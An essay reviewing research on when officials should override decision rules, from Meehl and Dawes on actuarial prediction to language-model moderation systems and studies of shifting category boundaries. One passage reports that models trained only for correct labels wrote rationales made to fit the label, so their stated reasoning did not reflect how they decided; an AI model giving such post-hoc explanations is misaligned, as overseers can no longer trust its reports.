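In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argued that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. Suppose one applicant to a graduate program has an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that a high score should partly make up for lower grades, but few know by how much.

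Dawes's best illustration is a 1972 study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. Doctors examined biopsy slides, rated several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features modestly predicted survival. The doctors had seen useful information in the slides that their overall ratings failed to reflect.

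Inconsistency may explain part of the loss. Psychologists have built formulas that imitate a single expert's judgments, and the formula usually predicts better than the expert. Lewis Goldberg tried this with 29 clinical psychologists who used a personality test to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and for 26 of them the formula was more accurate. A formula always gives the same answer for the same file, whereas an expert's answer can change with tiredness or distraction.

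The exact weights seem to matter little. *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, by the philosophers Bishop and Trout, describes how Dawes and a colleague gave the factors random weights, ensuring only that each factor counted in the right direction. These formulas still beat the experts. In Dawes's data on graduate students at the University of Oregon, an equal weighting of test score, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of .48 with the faculty's later ratings. The admissions committee's correlation was .19, although that figure is based on only 23 students, all of whom had been admitted.

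People who build a formula can also check its predictions against actual outcomes. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check years later whether a diagnosis was right, or keep records that would stop them from misremembering their forecasts. Similarly, officials who never find out how their exceptions turned out cannot learn which ones to stop making.

Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by how well they do on average. Suppose ten prisoners have identical records and seven will complete parole. Someone using only the records has no basis for treating the ten differently. The best yes-or-no prediction is "will complete" for all of them, which is right seven times. If the score rewards accurate probabilities, the best prediction is 70% for each. The same holds for every group with identical records, so the best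 predictor is a table of success rates. Past rates are a good estimate of those rates as long as new cases resemble old ones. To beat the table, a person needs a fact that the record leaves out, as the doctors Alur and colleagues studied apparently had.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example of such a fact. In Grove and Meehl's retelling, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. The researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to stick to 84%.

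The broken leg is private information and doesn't change the category "will go to the movies". The example is still relevant to boundary revision, because an official who revises a boundary also begins by deciding that the case is special.

Grove and Meehl accept that rare facts can be important. Each may be too unusual to include in the formula, but together the many different ones may affect a sizable group of people. They object that most supposed exceptions are nothing like a broken leg. Anyone can verify a hip cast, and everybody knows how it affects a person's plans. A parole board that makes an exception for a prisoner because he seems remorseful may be wrong both about his remorse and about whether remorse prevents crime.

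Grove and Meehl also argue that a clinician and a formula are equally accurate when they agree, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases in which they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, but the studies show that they rarely are. Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians who reject the formula's answer because of a supposed "broken leg" exception tend to be wrong.

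However, a clinician can disagree with a formula without having any exception in mind. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that most disagreements may come from poor and inconsistent weighting of ordinary facts. A clinician might be right about most of the exceptions she sees and still be less accurate than the formula overall, because her other disagreements cause more errors than the exceptions prevent. Telling her to ignore exceptions would then make her even less accurate. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had addressed this possibility, though researchers have since counted overrides by judges and probation officers. They thought that if it proved correct, clinicians should depart from the formula only occasionally and for clear-cut reasons.

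Experiments in which people know the rule test this view more directly. Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked people to pick past winners of a baseball award from pairs of candidates. They told participants, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers. Participants averaged fewer than 14 whether they knew a lot about baseball or a little, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because it used the rule less often. Goldberg had earlier found that experts who received a simple diagnostic rule also did worse than the rule. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tested this in only a few settings.

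Extra information can even make predictions worse. Bishop and Trout cite several studies in which people who read a file and held an unstructured interview predicted less accurately than they would have from the file alone. An interview produces many vivid details, any of which may look like a broken leg, a fact that justifies an exception.

An apparent exception may also look less special beside other cases. Dawes's department at Oregon planned to automatically reject applicants below a certain score. To test the plan, he secretly passed on to his colleagues any low-scoring applicant who seemed to have a particular strength. They rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes and colleagues explain that for each of them, another applicant had a higher score and a comparable strength. An official who sees one file at a time doesn't see such comparisons.

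### The break-even condition

How many mistaken exceptions can an official afford? Suppose a decision has two possible answers, both kinds of error cost the same, and she departs from the rule in k cases. Let p be the share of those cases in which the rule was wrong. With only two answers, departing from a wrong one produces a right one, so she gains pk correct decisions. In the remaining (1 − p)k cases the rule was right, and she loses a correct decision each time. The net change is

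pk − (1 − p)k = k(2p − 1)

She improves on the rule only if p is greater than one half.

In an invented example, a rule gives the right answer in 800 of 1,000 cases. An official spots 20 true exceptions, where the rule is wrong, but also mistakes 80 ordinary cases for exceptions. The rule is right in 80% of these false exceptions, so by overriding it she spoils 64 correct decisions and fixes 16 wrong ones by luck. The table compares this with the result if she sees only 10 false exceptions.

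| | 80 false exceptions | 10 false exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the rule (k) | 100 | 30 |
| Rule was wrong | 20 + 16 = 36 | 20 + 2 = 22 |
| Rule was right | 64 | 8 |
| Share in which the rule was wrong (p) | 36% | 73% |
| Change in correct decisions | −28 | +14 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 772 | 814 |

She spots true exceptions equally well in both columns. Each false exception reduces her correct decisions by 0.6 on average (0.8 lost minus 0.2 gained), so 20 true exceptions offset up to 33 false ones. They offset fewer when the rule is more accurate. If the rule were right in 95% of ordinary cases, each false exception would reduce her correct decisions by 0.9, and 20 true ones would offset only 22.

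An official's exceptions can cause more errors than they prevent without her noticing. In the first column, she can point to 36 people whom the rule would have treated wrongly, so she may believe that her judgment is working. Grove and Meehl think clinicians make this mistake when they remember the errors they could have prevented and forget the ones they would have caused. Meehl's remedy was to record how often a clinician is right when she says a case is different, and to ignore her if the actuarial table does better. This is why his 1954 book ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word."

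With more than two possible answers, the condition is stricter because an official can replace one wrong answer with another. If she finds the right alternative only half the time, p has to exceed two thirds.

The threshold also moves when one error is worse than the other. Let B be the harm she prevents by correcting a wrong answer and C the harm she causes by spoiling a right one. Departing from the rule is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or in other words if

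p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a hospital has a rule for admitting patients with chest pain, and sending home someone with a heart attack is nine times as bad as admitting someone without one. A doctor who overrides the rule to admit patients does more good than harm if she is right more than one time in ten, but if she overrides it to send patients home, she has to be right more than nine times in ten.

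With harms weighted this way, if all 100 of her departures were extra admissions, the official in the first column would prevent 36 × 9 = 324 units of harm and cause 64, despite making 28 more errors than the rule. MacIver (2011), a blog post, uses a heart-attack example to defend overrides in one direction only. If doctors may add patients to those the rule admits but never remove any, they cannot miss a heart attack that the rule would have caught. They may make more errors in total and still save lives, provided the hospital has room for the extra patients.

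### Familiar cases and changing populations

Most of the studies behind this view used cases that suit a formula. Meehl limited his question to predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, and he thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Researchers also needed an outcome to score the predictions against, which an interpretive category such as "couple" doesn't have. Dawes suggested equal-weight formulas even for outcomes nobody can measure, such as an applicant's eventual fulfillment in a profession, but nobody can check whether such a formula is more accurate than a committee.

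Average accuracy over many cases also reveals little about accuracy on the few novel ones. The hypothetical caseworker who made unjustified exceptions in 1% of ordinary claims made more errors overall than the program, but she decided four of the ten novel claims correctly, while the program got none right. A researcher who compared only their totals would miss her advantage on the novel claims.

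The studies do not show that experts have any such advantage. Recht points out that if new cases turn out completely differently from old ones, neither the clinician nor the formula will be able to predict them. The clinician's experience also comes from the past.

When clinicians have predicted better than statistical methods, they have often had better information. In one study, a specialist who had examined critically ill patients predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the specialist may have noticed useful signs that the system did not include. They add that a newer version, APACHE-III, later predicted survival better than such judgments.

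A formula can also lose its advantage when the population changes. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, whereas medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Grove and Meehl doubt that moderate differences between populations matter much. A formula that is 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere can lose 10% in a new clinic and still be ahead. Clinicians face the same problem, since they bring habits from wherever they trained. This argument is reasonable for gradual change but less convincing when a factor suddenly means something else, as a shared address does when it belongs to a homeless shelter.

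According to *Second order decisions*, firm rules suit someone who faces many similar decisions, even if the rules are crude. Small, reversible steps are better for someone who lacks reliable information and has reason to fear unforeseen harm. A benefits office has both problems, because it handles thousands of similar claims and an occasional one that nobody planned for.

Dawes and colleagues reject the complaint that formulas are rigid, because people can update them as outcomes come in. They cite research that used college grades and admissions test scores to predict students' performance at 82 law schools. Weights that combined a school's own results with the average across schools generally predicted better than either the school's weights from the previous year or the overall average. Clinicians can also propose new factors, including their own impressions, and researchers can test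 whether these help. Dawes and colleagues say people should "use their heads to improve their models" instead of correcting the output case by case.

This view rules out most overrides but allows the office to revise the category boundary, for example by adding a rule for shelter addresses, as long as it checks the results. Until the office changed the program, the two strangers would keep getting the wrong answer. Defenders of the fixed rule can accept this error only if caseworkers free to make exceptions would do more harm in other claims than they would prevent in this one.

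## The view that software can redraw boundaries too

The arguments for officials' judgment and for firm rules both concern a program that learns its boundary from past cases and keeps it until somebody retrains it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier learns only from labeled examples and never receives the policy people used to label them. In the benefits example, the weights come from past decisions about couples, and nothing in them records why the benefit treats couples differently.

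Many newer systems use large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions. An agency can give such a model its policy along with each case and edit the policy at any time. This could shorten the delay that Alkhatib and Bernstein described, because the agency doesn't have to wait for retraining if editing the policy is enough. Someone still has to notice that the policy needs editing.

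### Four ways to move a boundary

Suppose the benefits office wants its software to stop classing shelter residents as couples. It has four options:

| Method | What the office changes | When a shelter claim can get the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The program's weights | After new labels, training and release |
| Written policy | A sentence in the text supplied with each claim | At the next claim after the edit |
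| Labeled precedents | Decided cases in a library | At the next claim after the edit, if the new precedents outweigh the old |
| Reasoning about purpose | Nothing | Possibly at the first claim |

Retraining, editing the policy and adding precedents all depend on somebody noticing the problem with shelters, usually after a wrong decision. The first pair of strangers therefore still loses money, though the second pair may get the right answer the same afternoon instead of months later. Only a program that takes the rule's purpose into account could move the boundary while deciding the first claim, as Alkhatib and Bernstein say an official can.

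### Faster retraining

Most of the delay in retraining comes from collecting labels. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta. Policy staff label a few hundred examples and then train expert reviewers, which takes a couple of months. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, and each round of corrections adds several weeks. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months.

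The researchers put the policy into the model's input and trained the model with reinforcement learning. For each post, the model generated several answers with written reasoning, and training made the better-rewarded answers more likely. On three of Meta's moderation tasks, models trained this way on a few hundred examples often did as well as models trained to imitate tens of thousands of labels.

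Another approach is to retrain only part of the system. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), also at Meta, split moderation between two models. A content model writes one summary of an advertisement's images, video and text, and another of the linked web page. A text-only policy model then compares the summaries with a policy on misleading advertising. When the policy changes, engineers retrain the policy model without retraining the larger content model.

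Text is also easy to alter, so the company can make up examples of violations. A third model took real, honest advertisements and wrote summaries of misleading versions, for example by making the web page contradict the advertisement. The researchers then trained a policy model without any real violations. They measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) with recall (the share of violations that the system flags). Its F1 for violations was within 0.2% of that of a model trained on all the data.

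So a company can prepare its software for violations it has never seen, if someone can describe them. The benefits office could likewise have generated shelter claims before the shelter opened, if anyone had thought of shelters. The split between the two models creates a new weakness, though, because the policy model receives only the content model's summary. Ahmed and colleagues train the content model to emphasize details that matter under the current policy, so its summary may omit a detail that a new policy depends on.

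### The policy as an input

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard consists of two models that anyone can download and run. They take a policy and a piece of content, and return a classification and the reasoning behind it. The office could add the sentence "A shelter address does not count as a shared home" to its policy without changing the models' weights. OpenAI says a similar internal tool lets it update safety policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

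The method needs a lot of computing power, and in some recent launches this kind of checking used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that in one OpenAI test, where a model had to match the reference labels under several policies at once, the larger safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model of this type that is small enough for devices with limited computing power. It can either answer immediately or first write out how the supplied policy applies.

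In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on 4,000 posts they had labeled from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only 2.7% of those posts broke the rules, so both scores depend on fewer than 30 violations. Giving models detailed rules as well as category names roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The researchers left open how models would respond to a change of policy.

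A model given a policy may still classify by patterns it learned in training. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by taking content that broke a supplied rule, deleting only that rule, and running the model again. The correct answer was now "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its answer to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%. Shuffling the order of the rules reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from about 82% to 74%.

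An office that edits its policy therefore can't assume the boundary has moved. It might delete the rule about shared addresses and find that the program still enforces it. Majumdar and colleagues saw something similar with Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on its own fixed list of harms. Supplying Bluesky's policy raised its F1 on random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, but the general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44.

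Developers have responded by training models on pairs of examples in which only the rules differ. *SingGuard* (2026) evaluates the same content under different policies and recomputes the correct label each time, so a model that has memorized the usual answer will often be wrong. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs each image with one policy that prohibits it and one that allows it. It also tests models on 28 policies kept out of training, which is a better test of revision than new posts under an old policy. But people wrote these policies too, so the tests measure whether a model adopts somebody else's boundary.

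### Deciding by precedent

Instead of rewriting a rule, an office can collect decided cases and let the software compare each new case with them. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built such a system, called CaseLaw, for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns a post into a structured description, which includes its main claim, its topic and the original phrases most likely to matter.
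2. A second model converts the description into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each of these cases has its own similarity threshold. If the new post meets it, the case counts as one vote for its label.
5. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case meets its threshold, the post goes to a person.

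Moderators change the policy by relabeling cases, adding new ones or adjusting thresholds. No model needs retraining, and the change applies to the next post.

A single new precedent may not be enough to move the boundary, however. Suppose the benefits office had a system like this, and the pair from the shelter resembled three past claims (the numbers are invented):

| Past claim | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Counts? |
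|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married pair in a rented flat | couple | 0.83 | 0.80 | yes |
| Unmarried pair in a hostel room | couple | 0.81 | 0.75 | yes |
| Flatmates with separate bills | single | 0.72 | 0.80 | no |

The system returns "couple" by two votes to none. A caseworker corrects the decision and adds the claim to the library as "single". The next pair from the shelter matches that claim almost perfectly, but the system still returns "couple", by two votes to one. To change the result, the office must add more shelter cases or raise the thresholds of the two old "couple" cases above 0.83. If it raises the thresholds, those two cases will also stop counting in some claims by real couples.

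Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy revision then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's precision, averaged over the four levels, fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. Both measures fell further for a fine-tuned model, from about 77% to 65%, and for a rival system that also retrieved examples from an editable library, from about 79% to 66%. The rival system passes its examples to a fine-tuned model, which may still apply the boundary it learned in training, whereas CaseLaw only counts the labels of the examples it retrieves.

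These are good results for adaptation, but the experts had already decided which posts belonged on each side of the new boundary. CaseLaw applied their revision to other posts, and would have applied a bad revision just as closely.

Majumdar and colleagues also gave their models examples of past moderation decisions in place of detailed rules, and the results depended on which examples they chose. With typical examples of each violation, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy. When the researchers instead chose the examples most similar to each post, performance dropped sharply because the models flagged too many posts. The similar examples all came from posts that Bluesky had labeled, while the safe examples came from a separate collection, so the models may have lacked close matches among permitted posts.

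### Reasoning about what a rule is for

An edited policy or a new precedent helps the second pair from the shelter. To help the first pair, a program would have to work out that a rule about shared homes makes no sense for strangers in a dormitory. A language model can at least attempt this. Its developers can give it the reason for a rule as well as the wording, and have it generate reasoning before it answers.

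*From Literal to Liberal* (2025) contains test cases in which a rule's wording and its purpose conflict. In one, a shop accepts no returns without a receipt. A customer brings back an unopened gift with all its tags, from a brand that only this shop sells. A receipt normally helps prove that the goods came from the shop, which nobody doubts in this case. The question is whether the shop's software should offer store credit.

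*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared how often 303 people and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made exceptions to a stated policy. The models rarely did. The people made exceptions more often, especially when the departure from the policy was small or strict enforcement would do disproportionate harm.

Newer models may follow rules even more closely. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger was badly hurt in a car accident, and the court had to choose between Nebraska law, which would give her $750,000 for pain and similar losses, and Kansas law, which caps such damages at $250,000. Some participants had to apply a firm rule, which selected the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply a looser standard, which selected the state with the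 "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a further check. The judges gave it 52% of the time. They chose the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, though the law required it in 46%, with a larger shortfall under the standard than under the rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have wanted the victim to receive full compensation. *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier paper by Posner and Saran, found that an older model, GPT-4o, was more rule-bound than judges in a war crimes appeal, although it agreed with them most of the time.

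Someone who thinks people see too many exceptions would conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Posner and Saran are more cautious, noting that a standard gives judges some discretion, so a departure from the expected answer is not necessarily an error. But the judges' results do not show that they revised the law well. A legislature chose the cap, and a judge who avoids it because the victim's injuries are terrible may be replacing a policy she dislikes. The case was also routine, and briefs from both sides set out the relevant law.

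Reasoning before answering seems to make models apply the text more faithfully. It raised the share of correct changes in Li and colleagues' deletion test, and the models that followed the law most closely in Posner and Saran's checks were recent reasoning models. This is useful when the policy is right, but it does not help the two strangers if the policy defines people with the same address as a couple.

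A model's written reasoning is also weak evidence of how it reached its answer. When Liu and colleagues rewarded models only for correct labels, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models increasingly produced rationales made to fit the label. A model might therefore write a paragraph about the purpose of a benefit that had no influence on its decision.

Developers could tell a model to make exceptions whenever a rule defeats its own purpose. The same break-even condition would then apply to the model as to an official.

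### Language models in officials' jobs

Benefits and social work are harder tests than moderation because the files are messier and the criteria less complete. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used questionnaire records on the housing, health and other circumstances of homeless people in St. Louis. The records covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. For many pairs of households, the researchers asked a model which should have priority for long-term housing, then combined the answers into a ranking. To keep the records confidential, they ran two small models on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek's 7B chat model.

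The researchers ran each model twice on the same households and compared the two rankings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Llama's two rankings had a correlation of 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the group. DeepSeek's had a correlation of 0.48 for single adults but only 0.03 for young people. A household's place in line would have depended heavily on which run the office used. The rankings also had little relation to the scoring systems the city used, and Llama's tended to have a slight negative correlation with the main one.

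Caseworkers' decisions were hard to predict by any method. The main scoring system predicted which single adults received intensive housing help with an AUC of 0.69. Llama's AUC was about 0.62, and DeepSeek's was close to chance. For families and young people, no ranking had an AUC above 0.57. Caseworkers can only offer housing that is available, so these figures don't show whose priorities were better.

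The prompt included the principle that services should depend on need and available resources, but not the scoring rules. The models had to use their own definitions of need, so it isn't surprising that these differed from the city's. The disagreement between two runs of the same model is more damaging to this view, because a redrawn boundary can't last if it changes by chance from one run to the next.

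That finding applies only to two small models. In a separate task with ten pairs of households, the researchers tested eight other models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. These mostly gave the same answer each time they saw the same pair, but from pair to pair they varied in whether they favored the household in greater need or the one more likely to stay housed. Laypeople had been similarly inconsistent. GPT-5 also gave 200 consistent answers in a case with written law to apply, which suggests that instability is not inherent in language models. CaseLaw's design avoids most of this instability. With its own trained description model, it retrieved the same top five precedents for every post across five runs. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the descriptions instead, the top five changed for 11.6% of safe posts.

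Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, studied case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. Caseworkers there write a plan for each family, with activities such as learning to control anger. The researchers had Llama 3.1 mark which of about 6,000 notes were relevant to the family's planned activities, and compared the results with their own labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for families with short cases, 0.40 for long ones and 0.47 for the longest.

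The model made some of the mistakes because it lacked local knowledge. For instance, it did not connect a hospital's acronym with a plan for mental health treatment. In other cases the researchers themselves were unsure. One plan called for the agency to help separated parents work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. The researchers had to ask colleagues at the agency whether her notes counted as progress on the plan, and learned that managers and frontline staff might disagree.

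The longest cases are the most relevant to boundary revision. New problems, such as a parent's drug use or arrest, kept arising in these families, and caseworkers dealt with them before anyone had updated the plan. A model that checks notes against the written plan will class this work as irrelevant, because software that takes a policy as input is only as current as the text it is given.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven models and 35 experts received fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. Polish disability boards must decide whether such people need constant or long-term help, which depends on whether they can meet their "basic life needs" alone. The regulations leave that phrase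 open to interpretation.

Most of the psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs in their definitions. Most of the physicians thought mainly of eating, dressing, washing and moving around. The physicians granted support less often, although the two professions rated the people's functioning similarly. The models' definitions and decisions were closer to those of the physicians. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition, but this did not lead it to answer "yes" more often.

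"Basic life needs" is an interpretive category and the professions disagree about it, so this doesn't show that the models were wrong. Given an open term, the models adopted a boundary that one profession already used. The researchers suggest that this boundary may come from patterns in the training data or from later training. They did not test whether a broader written definition would change the decisions, which is the obvious next step for a board that wants a broader definition.

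### Who may change the boundary

If a language model recognizes the shelter problem while deciding the first claim, its decision is equivalent to an override. The policy text is the same for the next pair, so the model has to reach the same conclusion again. For the new boundary to last, somebody has to store it as a sentence in the policy, a set of precedents or new weights.

A stored change also spreads much faster than a caseworker's informal practice, because an edited sentence can apply to every claim in the agency within minutes. Mistakes spread just as fast, so it matters more who is allowed to make changes.

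In the systems described here, people keep that power. OpenAI lets the developer who uses its model choose the policy, and human moderators supplied the revised labels in CaseLaw's tests. A designer could remove this step by having the software save each of its own decisions as a precedent. One wrong answer about a shelter would then count as a vote in the next shelter claim, and each further wrong answer would add another vote. Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases in a library can amplify labeling errors even when people choose the labels.

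Posner and Saran raise the same issue for courts. Legal realists, who hold that judges decide cases partly on moral and practical grounds, think departures from existing law may help the law develop and keep public support. A program would have to depart from existing law to provide these benefits, and it would then be exercising a power that legislatures and voters gave to judges.

A caseworker also needs someone else's approval to make a revision last, because she usually cannot set rules for her colleagues. The office could let either her or the software propose a new rule about shelters for a manager to approve. The first two strangers would benefit only if a person or a program flagged their claim as unusual and held it until the manager decided.

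## Whether people's shifting boundaries follow the facts

Defenders and critics of discretion agree that an official's category boundaries shift, but disagree about why. Understanding what a rule is for would be a good reason to shift them, and a reason to trust her. But if they drift with the cases she has recently seen, a fixed program at least treats the same case the same way every time. Psychologists have studied such drift by changing how common a category is without changing the items themselves.

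### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues report seven studies with Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots for half a second each, in colors from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each dot was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the spectrum stayed at 50% for one group and fell in steps to 6% for the other. By the end, the group shown fewer blue dots was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the other group's answers had hardly changed. The researchers called this widening of a category as its members become rarer "prevalence-induced concept change".

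| Study | Participants | What the researchers changed | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots became rarer | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) |
| 2 | 39 | The same, with a warning that they would | 21.7 (17.8 to 25.8) |
| 3 | 91 | The same, without a warning | 22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| | | With an instruction to answer consistently | 27.8 (23.7 to 31.9) |
| | | With the instruction and a possible $10 bonus | 15.3 (12.1 to 18.4) |
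| 4 | 37 | Blue dots became rarer gradually | 15.9 (11.6 to 20.4) |
| | | Blue dots became rarer suddenly | 15.3 (11.0 to 19.5) |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common | −8.1 (−12.3 to −4.1) |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces became rarer | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.5) |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals became rarer | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |

The coefficient measures how differently the two groups' answers changed over the course of a study, with zero meaning no difference. It does not translate directly into a percentage, and the figures for dots, faces and proposals are not on a common scale. In Study 3, the chance of a bonus made the shift smaller but did not remove it, and the instruction alone did not reduce it. In Study 5, the category narrowed.

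Study 7 most resembles an official's work. The students acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 short proposals, with no time limit on any of them. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would cause itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the category. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist should not call more spots tumors because she has seen few tumors lately. Some official categories, such as "most urgent case this week", also depend on what other cases there are. But whether two people are a couple doesn't depend on other claimants, so a caseworker has no good reason to apply "couple" more widely after a run of single claimants.

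One explanation, range-frequency theory, is that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have seen (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025, *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*). For example, a dot four-fifths of the way from the purple end of the spectrum to the middle is bluer than 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the dots when half of them come from the purple half. When 94% do, the same dot is bluer than 0.94 × 0.8 = 75% of them, so it stands out as one of the bluer ones.

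The samples were small, and attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025), a conference abstract, reports two experiments in which the color shift appeared again. In an entry also titled *Prevalence-induced concept change* (2026) on the replication site FORRT, the psychologist Lukas Roeseler writes that he reproduced the analysis of Study 1 from the original data, but that his student did not find the effect with new online participants. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, an organization that repeats published studies, tested a version in which 201 women judged whether bodies were overweight. It did not find the shift, but it blamed a design that rarely showed the most ambiguous bodies.

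### Feedback reverses the shift

Psychologists who study visual search had long known of a change in the opposite direction, called the low-prevalence effect. When weapons become rare in a series of luggage X-rays, people miss a larger share of them. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the difference came from feedback, which participants in the dot studies had not received.

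In one experiment, 51 people judged dots in two sessions, one with feedback on whether each answer was right and one without. In each session the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people widened "blue", as before. With feedback, they narrowed it and missed more of the blue dots, including some of the bluest. Another 48 people did the same task with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. The results were similar, except that people who had the feedback session first did not widen the category in the later session without feedback.

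Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback can monitor only their own answers. If they notice that they are saying "no" more often, they may suspect that they have become too strict and so accept more doubtful dots. People with feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because there are so many more purple dots to misjudge, and they say "yes" less often.

### What each shift costs

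Both shifts are movements of a decision criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying "yes". Suppose an officer checks 1,000 claims for forged documents, 100 of which contain one. She forms an impression of how suspicious each claim is. Genuine claims average 0 on her scale and forged ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. She reports every claim above a certain line. Two standard measures describe her performance:

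d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is the share of forged claims she reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine claims she reports. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The first measure, d′, shows how well she can tell forged claims from genuine ones, and here it is 2 wherever she draws the line. The second, c, is her criterion, which is zero when the line is halfway between the two averages, negative when she reports more readily and positive when she is stricter.

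| Line | c | False alarms (900 genuine) | Misses (100 forged) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, a wider category | −0.5 | 278 | 7 | 285 |
| 1.0, neutral | 0 | 143 | 16 | 159 |
| 1.5, a narrower category | 0.5 | 60 | 31 | 91 |

The neutral line produced the fewest errors when half of all claims were forged, but a stricter line does better now that only a tenth are. The officer makes the fewest total errors with the line at about 2.1, where she raises 16 false alarms and misses 54 of the 100 forgeries. So people move the line in the direction that reduces their total errors when they receive feedback, and in the direction that increases them when they don't. A fixed classifier with the same ability and a neutral line would make 159 errors, more than the officer in the bottom row but far fewer than the one in the top row.

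Fewer errors do not always mean less harm, however. If missing a forgery is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the neutral line causes 143 + 9 × 16 = 287 units of harm, and either shift raises this to about 340. The officer who learns from feedback has responded to a real change, but she now makes the more harmful error more often. Neither shift involves new insight into the cases, and in the dot experiment d′ barely changed.

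### Blood cells and other medical images

Much more evidence supports the low-prevalence effect than the widening of categories. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in d′. The shift was larger when people received feedback after every trial. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals have favored striking results, so the true average could be lower.

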